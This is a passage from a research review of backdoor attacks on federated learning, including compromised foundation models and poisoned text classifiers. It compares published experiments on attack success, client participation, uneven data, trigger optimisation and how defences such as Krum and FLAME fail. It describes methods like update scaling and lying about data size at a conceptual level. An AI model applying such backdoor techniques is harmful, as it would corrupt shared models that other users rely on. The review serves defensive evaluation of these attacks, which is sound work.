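| Dataset and clients (per round) | Data across clients | No attack | Classic attack | Compromised foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
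| CIFAR-10, 100 (10) | Even | 3.9% | 4.0% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 (10) | Uneven | 7.6% | 8.1% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 (8) | Even | 0.5% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 (8) | Uneven | 0.5% | 2.7% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 (10) | Even | 2.0% | 40.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 (10) | Uneven | 11.3% | 29.4% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 (5) | Even | 0.3% | 63.9% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 (5) | Uneven | 0.4% | 19.6% | 83.4% |

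On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, the classic attack's success rate was almost the same as with no attack. It was higher when the compromised client took part in every round. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the server chooses compromised clients.

In the cross-silo tests, attacks succeeded less often when the data was uneven. The drop was clearest on CIFAR-100, where the success rate fell from 64% to 20%. In a second set of tests, where clients used different model architectures, the corresponding drop was only from 29% to 22%.

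The rival attack also depends on repeated poisoning. In a test with ten clients and evenly divided CIFAR-10 images, Wu and colleagues poisoned only the data for the initial model. Every client started from a backdoored model, but the attack's success rate gradually fell to about 10% by the end of training. When they also poisoned the data for the later distillation steps, the rate stayed above 80% throughout. The attacker needs to do nothing more after compromising the foundation model, but only because the server keeps repeating the poisoning.

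### How strong the classic attack was

The comparison's value depends on how well it reproduces the classic attack. Wu and colleagues trained for 50 rounds and amplified the attacker's updates by 300%. They refer to "the attacker client" without giving a number, so there was apparently just one. In the 100-client test, the server would have chosen it about five times.

An amplification of 300% falls well short of model replacement. If it means three times the original update, each poisoned update would move the model about 30% of the way to the attacker's version with ten clients per round, and 60% with five. Full replacement would need factors of ten and five, respectively. The experiment therefore doesn't test the strongest single-round attack, which works best when compromised clients are rarely selected.

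But limited amplification doesn't fully explain the weak results. A client that moves the model 30% of the way to a backdoored version in each of 50 rounds should achieve a success rate above 41%. In the CIFAR-100 test with 20 clients, a single attacker would have taken part in about 20 of the 50 rounds, yet the success rate was at most 7%.

The synthetic data are a likely reason. For the classic attack, Wu and colleagues added images with the trigger and *correct* labels to the server's synthetic dataset. They meant this to help the attacker, because the compromised client's mistakes on these images could spread to the shared model during distillation. But the server also trains on the correct labels before the first round and after every later one, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

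*Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, a related paper by the same researchers, Li, Wu and Wang, contains evidence of this effect. They also gave the classic attack a public dataset with correctly labelled triggers. Clients with different architectures exchanged predictions on this data instead of model updates. One of the 50 clients was compromised, and five clients took part in each round. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the nonsense word "cf" as the trigger for "negative".

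With evenly divided reviews and no attack, the models gave the attacker's answer to 33% of inputs containing the trigger because they made mistakes. Under the classic attack, this rate fell to 0.1%. Poisoning probably would not lower the rate, but training on correctly labelled triggers would.

In a smaller version of the experiment, all five clients took part in every round. Despite this handicap, the classic attack had a success rate of 42% to 95% across two text tasks and did better than the foundation-model attack in six of eight comparisons. On images, its success rate stayed below 20%. Continuous participation clearly helped, but the type of task mattered about as much.

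*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the group's first paper on the subject, reports a cleaner test of the classic attack. The synthetic data contained no triggered examples in this test, and the server used those data only for the initial model. One randomly chosen client among 100 poisoned its data and didn't amplify its updates. Fifteen clients trained per round for 50 rounds, so the compromised client would have taken part seven or eight times. The ranges below cover even and uneven data.

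| Task, 100 clients | No attack | Classic attack | Compromised foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 11% to 22% | 64% to 66% | Over 99% |
| News topics | 1% to 2% | 7% to 8% | 94% to 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% to 8% | 6% to 11% | 74% to 79% |

On film reviews, a single client sending unscaled updates raised the success rate by more than 40 percentage points, although the rate declined as training went on. The trigger was again "cf", which honest clients' reviews would rarely contain. The same attack had little effect on the other two tasks. With ten clients all taking part in every round, the success rate reached at least 98% on both text tasks.

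In these 2023 experiments, the foundation-model attack poisoned only the initial model, yet its backdoor survived 50 rounds, so the later fall to about 10% is not inevitable. The text models' very low learning rate may have slowed the forgetting. On CIFAR-10, the server in the later experiment kept training on clean synthetic data after every round.

The three papers suggest that an attacker with one rarely chosen client and modest or no amplification often fails, and that regular participation makes a large difference. They provide much less evidence about the effect of population size. Increasing the number of clients from ten to 100 on CIFAR-10 also reduced the compromised client's participation from every round to one round in ten, cut each client's data from 5,000 images to 500, and left the shared model less accurate. None of the experiments has more than 100 clients, so the claim that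 attackers can't compromise enough clients among millions is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

### One client among a hundred

Qin and colleagues tested DOPA, the long-lasting backdoor attack mentioned above, on almost the same population and got the opposite result. They compromised one of 100 clients, which random selection would include in about five of the attack's 50 rounds. The attack began from a clean, already trained model. In the ten rounds after the attack, its average success rate was 100% on CIFAR-10 data divided fairly evenly among clients.

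The following table compares this attack with others that have a similar level of participation. The average number of compromised clients per round is based on random selection.

| Attack and task | Clients (per round) | Compromised | Average per round | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic attack, CIFAR-10, server trains on correctly labelled triggers | 100 (10) | Apparently 1 | 0.1 | 4% to 8% |
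| Classic attack, film reviews | 100 (15) | 1 | 0.15 | 64% to 66% |
| Neurotoxin, CIFAR-10 | 100 (10) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Neurotoxin, CIFAR-10 | 100 (10) | 10 | 1 | 64% |
| A3FL, CIFAR-10 | 100 (10) | 1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| DOPA, CIFAR-10 | 100 (10) | 1 | 0.1 | 100% |

The last four rows come from the same simulation by Qin and colleagues. Neurotoxin failed with one compromised client and worked fairly well with ten, when about two thirds of rounds would have included at least one of them. A3FL and DOPA needed only one. The number of clients an attacker needs can differ by a factor of ten or more between methods in the same population, so any claim that attackers need a certain percentage of clients applies only to a particular attack.

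The number of compromised clients needed varies between experiments, even for the same method. In the single-client test of SPA described earlier, Neurotoxin reached 64% on CIFAR-10, with a window of 100 rounds instead of 50. A longer window should help, but the gap between 64% and less than 1% probably also reflects other choices in the set-up.

When Qin and colleagues made the mix of classes very uneven, A3FL's success rate with one compromised client fell from 99% to 17%, while DOPA's stayed at almost 100%. On the more even data, clipping with a tight bound of 0.1 reduced DOPA's rate to 91% and A3FL's to 24%.

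DOPA's backdoor also lasted. Under two of the defences that Qin and colleagues tested, its success rate stayed close to 100% until round 2,000, which is 1,950 rounds after the attack ended. Under a third defence, the backdoor remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds.

However, all the experiments used the same random seed, so they don't show how much the result depends on when the server happens to choose the compromised client. The client would appear five times on average, but in repeated runs the number would usually vary between one and nine.

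The larger doubt is how much of DOPA's success comes from the compromised client. Qin and colleagues noticed that the trigger sometimes worked 40% to 50% of the time even though a defence had rejected every poisoned update. They then tried the optimised trigger on a separate CIFAR-10 model that honest clients had trained from scratch, and it succeeded on 50.4% of images. An attacker with no compromised clients could therefore achieve about half of the headline success rate on CIFAR-10 by optimising the trigger on a similar model.

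The same explanation doesn't work for Tiny ImageNet. DOPA's success rate there was 78% with plain averaging but less than 1% under Krum, a defence that keeps only the update most similar to the others. The trigger had little effect by itself, so the poisoned updates must account for most of the success with plain averaging. The Tiny ImageNet result is therefore the better evidence that one client in 100, chosen at random about five times, can plant a working backdoor.

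## Experiments with uneven data across clients

Li and colleagues also claim that very uneven data can hinder attacks through compromised clients. Their group's tests give this some support, since attack success rates fell with uneven class mixes when every client took part in every round. Results from other experiments are mixed. Uneven data can make a backdoor harder to plant but can also make a poisoned update harder to recognise.

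Much depends on how the data is uneven. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of difference between clients. Clients can hold different amounts of data, as a large bank and a small one do; different mixes of classes, as when one hospital mostly treats a single disease; or different versions of the same class, such as sevens in different people's handwriting.

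### Different amounts of data

FedAvg usually weights each update by the number of examples behind it. If a compromised client has $n_a$ examples and each honest client $i$ in the same round has $n_i$, the weight of the poisoned update is

$$\frac{n_a}{N}, \qquad N = n_a + \sum_{\text{honest } i} n_i .$$

If the compromised client has 100 examples and nine honest clients have 1,000 each, the total number of examples, $N$, is 9,100. Weighting by dataset size then gives the poisoned update 1.1% of the average, compared with 10% under equal weights. A small dataset also gives the attacker less to train on. Ye and colleagues found that updates from malicious clients with little data carried less of the backdoor, which made them more similar to honest updates.

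A client can remove this disadvantage in weight by lying about its data size. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that the server has no effective way to check the reported size. The table continues the example with ten clients.

| What the compromised client reports | Weight of its update | Factor for full replacement |
|---|---|---|
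| 100 examples (the truth) | 1.1% | 91 |
| 1,000 examples | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 examples | 53% | 1.9 |
| Any number, if the server uses equal weights | 10% | 10 |

With equal weights, clients gain nothing by lying about how much data they have, but the global model can be less accurate. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) compared aggregation rules without any attack, on three datasets where a few clients held much more data than the rest. Rules that ignore data size were consistently less accurate than rules that use it, because a model trained on more data tends to have smaller errors. Equal weights also give the client that claims a believable 100 examples nine times the influence it would have if clients were weighted by data size.

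The server can also check the amounts of data that clients report. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) proposes using a client's update, learning rate and average gradient to estimate how much data it has. The server can then exclude clients that keep reporting implausible amounts. This requires information about individual clients, and secure aggregation would hide some of it.

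Few attack experiments measure the effect of weighting. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) varied the weights by multiplying each client's data size by a random factor in every round. At the most uneven setting, the factor's standard deviation was half its mean. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% on handwritten digits and about 94% on CIFAR-10. But six malicious clients took part in each attacked round, and the random factors would have raised some of their weights while lowering others. The attack would be much harder if all the malicious clients had unusually little data and reported its size truthfully.

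### Different mixes of classes

A compromised client that holds only a few classes may struggle to produce an effective poisoned update. Zhu and colleagues think the main difficulty is a shortage of examples from the target class. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, suggest that clients with skewed data overfit to their few classes, and that what they learn about those classes can outweigh what they learn about the trigger.

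Zawad and colleagues ran Xie and colleagues' distributed attack with unscaled updates on handwritten characters, tweets and CIFAR-10, varying the maximum number of classes per client. Half of the clients in each round were malicious, and half of each malicious client's training data carried the trigger. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times with different data on the malicious clients. As clients held fewer classes, the attack's median success rate fell and the results varied more from run to run.

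Much of that variation depended on which classes the malicious clients held. Zawad and colleagues measured how far the malicious clients' class mix was from the overall mix with the chi-squared distance,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{c} \frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i},$$

where $O_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the malicious data and $E_i$ is its frequency in all the training data. Attacks worked better when this distance was small. In a further test, the attackers imitated what they believed to be the overall mix. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded 84% of the time when their information was accurate, 33% when it was off by a distance of 0.5, and 18% at a distance of 0.9.

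So uneven data mainly hinder an attacker who has to use whatever data the compromised clients hold. If the attacker can collect data to match the overall mix, the attack loses much less of its effectiveness. Zawad and colleagues also recovered part of the loss by changing when the poisoned examples appeared during local training. However, compromised clients made up half of the participants in every round of their experiments, so the effects may differ in size when a compromised client is rarely chosen.

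They also tested a rule that made the server wait before choosing the same client again. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 83% with a minimum wait of 10 rounds, 23% with 20 and 11% with 50. This supports the view that such attacks need compromised clients to participate often. But the paper's usual set-up has 200 clients and chooses 20 per round, so the server would run out of eligible clients with a 20-round wait. The test must have used different numbers, which makes the result hard to interpret.

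Several newer studies found that uneven class mixes had little effect on attack success. Zhu and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on three datasets, for Dirichlet parameters from 1,000 (almost even) down to 0.5. Its optimised trigger may partly exploit mistakes the model would make anyway, which would help explain the small effect. *BadPromptFL* (2025) attacked a system in which clients jointly train prompts for a model that handles images and text. Its success rate remained high on four datasets for parameter values between 0.9 and 0.1.

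Uneven data helped the attacker in some tests. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), success rates on CIFAR-10 were 4.86% higher on average with uneven data (parameter 0.5) than with even data. The paper suggests that uneven data made training less stable and the model more vulnerable. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) also reports that training took much longer and the attack became easier when each client held only one class of handwritten digits.

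These disagreements may partly reflect how uneven the data were. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, tests an even split and one moderately uneven split, with a Dirichlet value of 0.5. Qin and colleagues found the sharp drop for A3FL at 0.1, a more uneven split. Results at 0.5 therefore can't rule out a large effect when clients hold only a few classes.

### An attack that takes advantage of uneven data

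When honest clients hold different classes, their updates point in more varied directions and cancel out more. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, designed an attack called CollaPois around this. The attacker pools the data from all the compromised clients and trains a single backdoored model, $X$. Whenever the server chooses a compromised client, that client sends

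$$\Delta_a = \psi\,(X-w_t),$$

where $\psi$ is a random number between 0.9 and 1 in the main experiments. This resembles model replacement without the large scaling factor. Each poisoned update moves the model only a little, but all of them pull towards the same $X$.

Lai and colleagues also derive how many compromised clients the attack needs in the worst case, where honest updates pull the model away from $X$. Let $C/N$ be the compromised share of clients and let $\psi$ lie between $a$ and $b$. The angles between the honest updates and the line along which the attacker pulls have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, in radians. The model then still moves towards $X$ in a given round if

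$$\frac{C}{N} \ge \frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}.$$

With $\psi$ between 0.9 and 1 and no variation in the angles, the required share is 32% at 60 degrees, 13% at 75 degrees and zero at 81 degrees. The last figure is too low because the derivation replaces the cosine of each angle $\beta$ with $1-\beta^2/2$, which is inaccurate for large angles. The exact cosine gives 14%. The general conclusion still makes sense, because widely scattered honest updates offer less resistance. But the formula understates the number of compromised clients needed when data are very uneven, and it counts any movement towards $X$ as success, whether or not the backdoor works.

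The experiments used 5,600 clients for tweets and 3,400 for handwritten characters, and each client had a 1% chance of joining a round. An attacker controlling 1% of the clients would therefore have been present in about 43% of rounds for the tweets and 29% for the characters. This schedule is more realistic than those in many attack papers. CollaPois succeeded 79.9% of the time at a Dirichlet parameter of 100, 80.0% at 1 and 83.3% at 0.01. The success rates of ordinary data poisoning and model replacement also changed little across this range on the tweets.

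The gain is small, at about three percentage points across a 10,000-fold change in the parameter. The result is better evidence that uneven data do not necessarily hinder an attack than that they help it much.

The attack's success also varied widely between honest clients, which the average doesn't show. Lai and colleagues measured success on each client's own test data and grouped the clients by how badly the attack affected them. On handwritten characters, the success rate was 98.5% for the most affected 1% and 31.6% for the least affected half. The most affected clients also had a class mix closer to the attackers', with a similarity of 0.95 compared with 0.85 for the least affected half. Their updates probably point in roughly the same direction as the poisoned ones.

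The researchers ranked clients partly by the attack's success rate, so success was bound to differ between the groups. A more informative finding is that the groups with lower success also had data less similar to the attackers'. An operator who looks only at the average could miss a backdoor that works well against one group of users. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on the most affected quarter of honest clients, averaged over several defences. However, an attacker would have to compromise 50,000 phones to reach 0.5% of a population of ten million.

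### Different versions of the same class

Differences within a class matter most when the trigger is one version of that class, such as a car with racing stripes. The attacker tends to benefit when most images of such cars are on a few honest clients that the server seldom chooses, for the same reason that backdoors with rare triggers last longer.

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, tested natural-looking triggers instead of the artificial patches common in attack papers. Their attack, SABLE, used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to faces and trained the shared model to classify the person's hair as black. In a second task, a small blue cap above a stop sign made the model misclassify the sign as another traffic sign.

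The table compares SABLE with a simpler attack that used the same triggers. The Multi-Krum defence averages only the updates most similar to the others.

| Task and model | Aggregation | Simple attack | SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, ResNet-18 | Plain averaging | 77% | 81% |
| Sunglasses, ResNet-18 | Multi-Krum | 52% | 85% |
| Cap on stop sign, VGG-16 | Plain averaging | 97% | 100% |
| Cap on stop sign, VGG-16 | Multi-Krum | 63% | 98% |

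Natural triggers can work, but these attackers had a great deal of access. Two of the only eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Each client held a biased mix of classes, but Herath and colleagues didn't vary the degree of bias. All clients also had the same amount of data, so weighting by data size would have made no difference.

### Telling malicious updates from honest ones

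Many defences exclude updates that differ from the rest. This works best when honest updates resemble one another, which is less likely when clients hold different data. Ye and colleagues tested nine such defences with 100 clients, 25 per round, and 30% of participants malicious. They counted a defence as successful if it kept the attack success rate below 20% and reduced main-task accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

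Uneven class mixes weakened the defenses most. FLAME, which groups updates by similarity, and FreqFed, which compares them after a frequency transform, both worked in most settings. But on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the backdoor still succeeded 92% of the time under FLAME and 93% under FreqFed. When Ye and colleagues gradually lowered the parameter to make the mixes more uneven, FLAME stopped working below about 0.4.

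Uneven amounts of data weakened three of the nine defences, including FLAME and FreqFed. Giving clients different versions of the same class had little effect, although the tests covered only added noise and differences in handwriting. The point at which defences failed also depended on the task. On CINIC-10, a larger and more varied image dataset, the defences failed in almost all cases, and some failed even when the data was evenly distributed.

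The tests of class mix also varied the amount of data per client, because Ye and colleagues split each class separately among the clients. With ten equally common classes and 100 clients, the standard deviation of the amount per client is about 95% of the mean when the parameter is 0.1, and 44% when it is 0.5. Some of the damage at 0.1 could therefore come from uneven amounts of data.

In the most extreme case, each honest client holds a single class. A malicious client that labels all its pictures of unusual planes as trucks then behaves much like an honest client that has only trucks. Ye and colleagues tested this with the edge-case attack, and only FoolsGold, of the nine defences, stopped it. FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, and the malicious clients all drew on the same rare examples. If the attacker had only one client in a round, FoolsGold would have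 no group to find.

Ye and colleagues' results also limit how far Zawad and colleagues' findings apply. Both groups used the distributed attack with many malicious clients in each round. But where the defences failed in Ye and colleagues' tests, the backdoor usually succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when classes were spread very unevenly across clients. Ye and colleagues' clients trained a larger model for longer in each round, which may have helped the attackers learn the trigger despite their skewed data.

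Some defences cope with uneven data. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2. The backdoor succeeded 89% of the time under Multi-Krum, 15% under FLAME and less than 2% under FeRA, the paper's own defence. FLAME did much better here than against the distributed attack with a parameter of 0.1, so the point at which a defence fails depends on the attack as well as the data.

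Combining defences may also help. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) used 20 clients and a parameter of 0.5. An attacker who knew the defences could defeat individual ones with one to four malicious clients, but three combinations of defences withstood eight.

Ye and colleagues suggest limiting a backdoor's spread with personalised federated learning, in which each client adapts the model to its own data. This does not guarantee protection, since CollaPois also infected clients in two personalised systems.

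### When uneven data help or hinder the attacker

Qin and colleagues' single-client tests of A3FL show both effects. The table gives the attack's success rates under six of the aggregation rules they tested, with fairly even data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9) and very uneven data (0.1). The median rule takes the middle value for each weight, and Zeno scores how suspicious each update looks.

| Aggregation rule | Fairly even data | Very uneven data |
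|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99% | 17% |
| Norm clipping, bound of 1 | 99% | 13% |
| Median | 13% | 1% |
| FLAME | 8% | 12% |
| Zeno | 9% | 36% |
| Krum | 11% | 71% |

Uneven data reduced A3FL's success under ten of the 13 rules that Qin and colleagues tested at both levels, and increased it under the other three. A plausible explanation for the large rise under Krum is that Krum keeps only one update, which can be the poisoned one when honest updates are widely scattered. The poisoned update is then not diluted at all. But the experiments used a single random seed, so the 71% could depend on Krum picking the compromised client in just a few rounds.

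The server has no detection for uneven data to weaken if it uses plain averaging, or if secure aggregation hides individual updates and it has no other way to check them. In these cases, uneven data matter mainly because they affect how hard it is to plant the backdoor. Li and colleagues' claim is then most plausible when the attacker has one client with few classes or little data and uses a simple attack. It is least plausible when the attacker can pool data from many clients, as in CollaPois, or use a stronger trigger, as in DOPA.

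Uneven data are more likely to help the attacker if the server relies on comparing individual updates, especially when honest clients hold only a few classes and the attacker has enough clients to plant the backdoor anyway. Ye and colleagues' tests with 30% malicious participants met these conditions. When the attacker controls a single, rarely chosen client, uneven data can still hurt the attack more than they help it by making the backdoor harder to plant, as they did for A3FL under most of the rules.

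## Re-tests and audits of published experiments

Papers on these attacks often report conflicting results, and much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in experimental setup. One example is backdoors in word-prediction models trained on Reddit posts. *Neurotoxin* planted some with an ordinary attack as a baseline for its own method. Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, simulated 1,000 clients, with ten taking part in each round, while *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences in the programme of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, used 80,000 clients.

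| Experiment | Compromised clients | Length of attack | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neurotoxin*, ordinary attack | One in every round | 100 rounds | Above 50% for 55 to 159 rounds |
| Neves | One in every round | 300 rounds | 39% after 100 rounds, 0% after 300 |
| Neves | 1%, chosen at random | 300 rounds | 0% after 100 rounds |
| *BackFed*, model replacement | 10%, chosen at random | 200 rounds | Above 95% for 200 rounds |

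*BackFed*'s backdoor lasted much better than the others, but the comparison can't show why. Its attacker controlled a larger share of clients and scaled up their updates, whereas *Neurotoxin*'s server clipped all updates. *BackFed* and Neves also used different trigger phrases.

Papers also measure success differently. Neves reports the highest success rate in a whole run, while *BackFed* averages the rate over the last 30 attacked rounds. In one *BackFed* test, where the server took the median of the updates, the attack peaked at 91% but averaged 60% over those last 30 rounds, so a paper could have reported either figure depending on the measure it used.

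Two experiments with "non-IID" data may divide it among clients very differently. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, compared the Dirichlet split with another popular method, FCJ, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. FCJ gave every client about 500 images, including some from every class, however uneven the setting. The Dirichlet split gave clients very different amounts of data and numbers of classes, which was closer to real federated datasets.

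### Schedules that assume the attacker is present

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues classes 12 of 16 attacks as continuous. This count describes how researchers have designed attacks and is weaker evidence about what a backdoor needs. The survey includes the edge-case attack in the count, although that attack's main tests poisoned only one round in ten. It Leaves out the distributed attack because one version is single-shot, even though the other version had all four attackers in every round.

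Two of the 12 continuous attacks also target vertical federated learning, in which a few organisations hold different information about the same people. These systems often have fewer than five participants, so getting chosen from a large population is hardly a problem.

Eight of the 16 attacks the survey counts need several cooperating clients, a condition that Nguyen and colleagues write is hard to meet in large systems. This count is arguably more relevant to the claim about scale. Seven of the eight attacks are also continuous.

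Neves is unusually open about assuming that the attacker has compromised enough clients for the server always to choose one. In the paper's "persistent" setting, one malicious client therefore takes part in each of 300 rounds. With ten of 1,000 clients chosen per round, an attacker would need to compromise about 370 clients to have at least one chosen in 99% of rounds, and about 450 for an even chance of having one chosen in all 300.

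Neves also tested random selection, with the same eight backdoor tasks. An attacker with 1% of the clients took part in about 30 of the 300 rounds. Its peak success rates were between 83% and 100%, compared with 94% to 100% for the persistent attacker. The two attackers differed more in how long their backdoors lasted. One backdoor made the model label dogs as trucks. Six hundred rounds after the attack, it still worked on 55% of images for the persistent attacker and 33% for the attacker with 1% of the clients.

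With 3% of the clients compromised, the attack did better after 600 rounds under random selection than under the persistent schedule on six of the eight tasks, even though many rounds had no attacker. Neves does not explain this, and it could be partly chance, but the result suggests that an attacker in these simulations gained little from being present in every round.

The most demanding test had one compromised client among 1,000. The client took part in about 15 of 1,000 rounds, somewhat more than the expected ten, and three backdoors on CIFAR-10 reached success rates of 79% to 97% by the end. This is good evidence that the attack doesn't need constant participation. But each round included few clients, which gave each poisoned update a lot of weight, and the attacker controlled the client for the whole period.

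### A review of 50 defence papers

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and identified six common weaknesses in how researchers test them.

| Weakness | How common it was | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% relied on MNIST digits | Attacks do little damage on MNIST anyway |
| Similar data on all clients | About 50% | Malicious updates are easier to spot |
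| Slow training algorithm | About 40% | The attacker has more rounds in which to do damage |
| Limited settings | Only 24% tested cross-device training | Costs and selection are different at scale |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | Almost any defence looks good |
| Accuracy reported only as an average | Only 4% looked at individual clients | Some clients may do much worse than the average |

The slow algorithm is FedSGD, in which each client computes a single gradient per round, whereas in FedAvg it trains for several steps.

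Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences to see how much these choices matter. One was the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. With 20% of clients malicious and FedAvg as the training algorithm, an attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. Another defence, FLDetector, flags clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. It caught every malicious client on MNIST but missed every one on FEMNIST, a dataset of characters handwritten by thousands of people.

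These tests used untargeted attacks, which try to make the whole model worse, so the numbers don't apply directly to backdoors. A backdoor affects few inputs and may need a much smaller change to the model. But the weaknesses in experimental design are general, and *Decoding FL Defenses* notes that papers on attacks can have them too.

The six weaknesses also bias results in different directions. Easy datasets and weak attacks make the defence look stronger, a slow training algorithm makes the attack look stronger, and leaving out cross-device training can do either. In a large cross-device simulation with posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, the attack had no effect even on plain averaging, which agrees with the claim that scale hinders attackers. But scale also rules out some defences. FLDetector needs a client's earlier updates for comparison, and a server that picks from millions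 of phones will rarely pick the same one twice.

### BackFed's re-test of the main attacks

*BackFed* re-implemented several well-known attacks and ran them under the same conditions. In the image tests, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients, which sent poisoned updates whenever the server selected them. The attack lasted 300 rounds and was followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The CIFAR-10 test had 100 clients, and the model had trained for 2,000 rounds before the attack. The FEMNIST test had 3,550 clients.

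The researchers also checked the code published with earlier papers and found "semantic bugs" that had inflated the reported success of several attacks. A program with a semantic bug runs normally but computes something other than what its programmers intended. As a hypothetical example, a test might count triggered pictures of birds as successes for an attack whose target class is "bird". Corrected code, rather than harder conditions, may therefore explain some of the gaps between *BackFed*'s results and the original ones.

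The table shows average success rates over the last 30 attacked rounds, with lifespans at a 50% threshold in brackets. Backdoors with a listed lifespan of 299 rounds may have lasted much longer, because the runs ended soon after that point.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, plain averaging | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58% (263) | 49% (127) | 65% (48) | 67% (51) |
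| Distributed trigger | 38% (0) | 10% (0) | 0.2% (0) | 0.2% (0) |
| Edge-case | 47% (0) | 47% (0) | 92% (198) | 94% (184) |
| A3FL | 97% (299) | 90% (299) | 60% (40) | 65% (78) |
| IBA | 100% (299) | 100% (299) | 98% (299) | 98% (299) |

The distributed attack did worse than a fixed pattern with the same number of pixels, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues had reported. *BackFed* attributes this to the original schedule, in which the parts of the trigger always reached the model together. Under random selection they arrive separately, and honest clients can undo one part before the next arrives. If ten of 100 clients are compromised and ten train per round, fewer than 1% of rounds include four or more compromised clients, and fewer still include one for each part of the trigger.

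When the researchers restored a participation schedule like the original one, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer. A mistake in the re-implementation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. This is also the clearest case in which an attack's reported strength depended on when compromised clients were assumed to take part.

The edge-case attack shows a problem with lifespan as a measure. On CIFAR-10, its success rate peaked at 50.5%, barely above the threshold, so its lifespan was zero. The lifespan would be zero whether the backdoor worked on 47% of inputs for the next 300 rounds or stopped working immediately.

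*BackFed* also tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon, the two methods designed to make backdoors last, and found that they worked less well when the compromised clients trained on different data. With Neurotoxin, for instance, clients with different data choose different weights for the backdoor, so it spreads over more of the model, including parts that honest training soon overwrites.

This problem didn't arise in the original experiments, which had only one compromised client in each attacked round. It would matter most for an attacker who poisons whatever data are already on many phones. An attacker with full control of the clients, which the usual threat model allows, could give them all the same training data.

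### Optimised triggers that work without poisoning

A3FL and IBA held up best under random selection, at least on CIFAR-10. Both adjust the trigger to the current shared model. In A3FL, one compromised client optimises a small patch of pixels and shares it with the other compromised clients. In IBA, the attacker trains a second neural network to generate a trigger for each image.

But on CIFAR-10, IBA's trigger already had a success rate of up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything. This part of its success comes from a weakness of the model, not from a backdoor. The same is true of DOPA's trigger, which worked on about half of the images when tested on a clean model.

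*BackFed*'s tests of defences support the same conclusion. The researchers gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, and on CIFAR-10 it removed more than 80% of them. The success rate of the fixed pattern fell from 58% to 12%, and that of A3FL from 97% to 61%, but IBA's stayed at 100%. The updates that got through may have contributed to IBA's success, but if removing so many had no visible effect, IBA probably doesn't depend much on poisoned updates.

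On FEMNIST, A3FL reached only 60%, slightly less than the fixed pattern. *BackFed* suggests that small greyscale images leave less room to optimise a trigger.

The problem also occurs without artificial triggers. In one task, Neves removed all dogs from the honest clients' training data, and the attacker taught the model to label dogs as cats. A model never trained on dogs might well do this without an attack. In several tasks with such unfamiliar classes, the success rate was already above 60% when the attack began.

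A fairer measure of what compromised clients achieve would be the increase over the success rate on an honestly trained model. If $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}$ is that baseline, the increase is

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}} .$$

IBA's increase on CIFAR-10 would be as little as 40 percentage points, which is less than the fixed pattern's increase if that pattern's baseline is close to zero. In that case, the fixed pattern might be the better test of whether federated learning itself is vulnerable, even though IBA is more dangerous to users.

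### Single-shot attacks and clipping

*BackFed* also tested model replacement in a single round. With plain averaging, the attack success rate was 99% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on handwritten characters. Norm clipping reduced these rates to 0% and 0.5%.

Clipping did less to stop the repeated attacks. It lowered the fixed pattern's success rate only from 58% to 49% on CIFAR-10 and did not lower it at all on FEMNIST. Repeated attacks can use updates of ordinary size, which clipping barely shrinks. The contrast is the best experimental support for a narrower version of Li and colleagues' claim: an attacker with a simple trigger seems to need repeated participation when the server clips updates.

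Clipping also had little effect on accuracy, reducing it on FEMNIST from 75% to 73% in a test without an attack. Some other defences did far more harm. A method that reverses the server's step for weights on which clients disagree kept the success rate of most repeated attacks on FEMNIST below 1%, but accuracy without an attack was only 28%. Few operators would accept such low accuracy, and the attacks may have failed because the model learned so little of anything.
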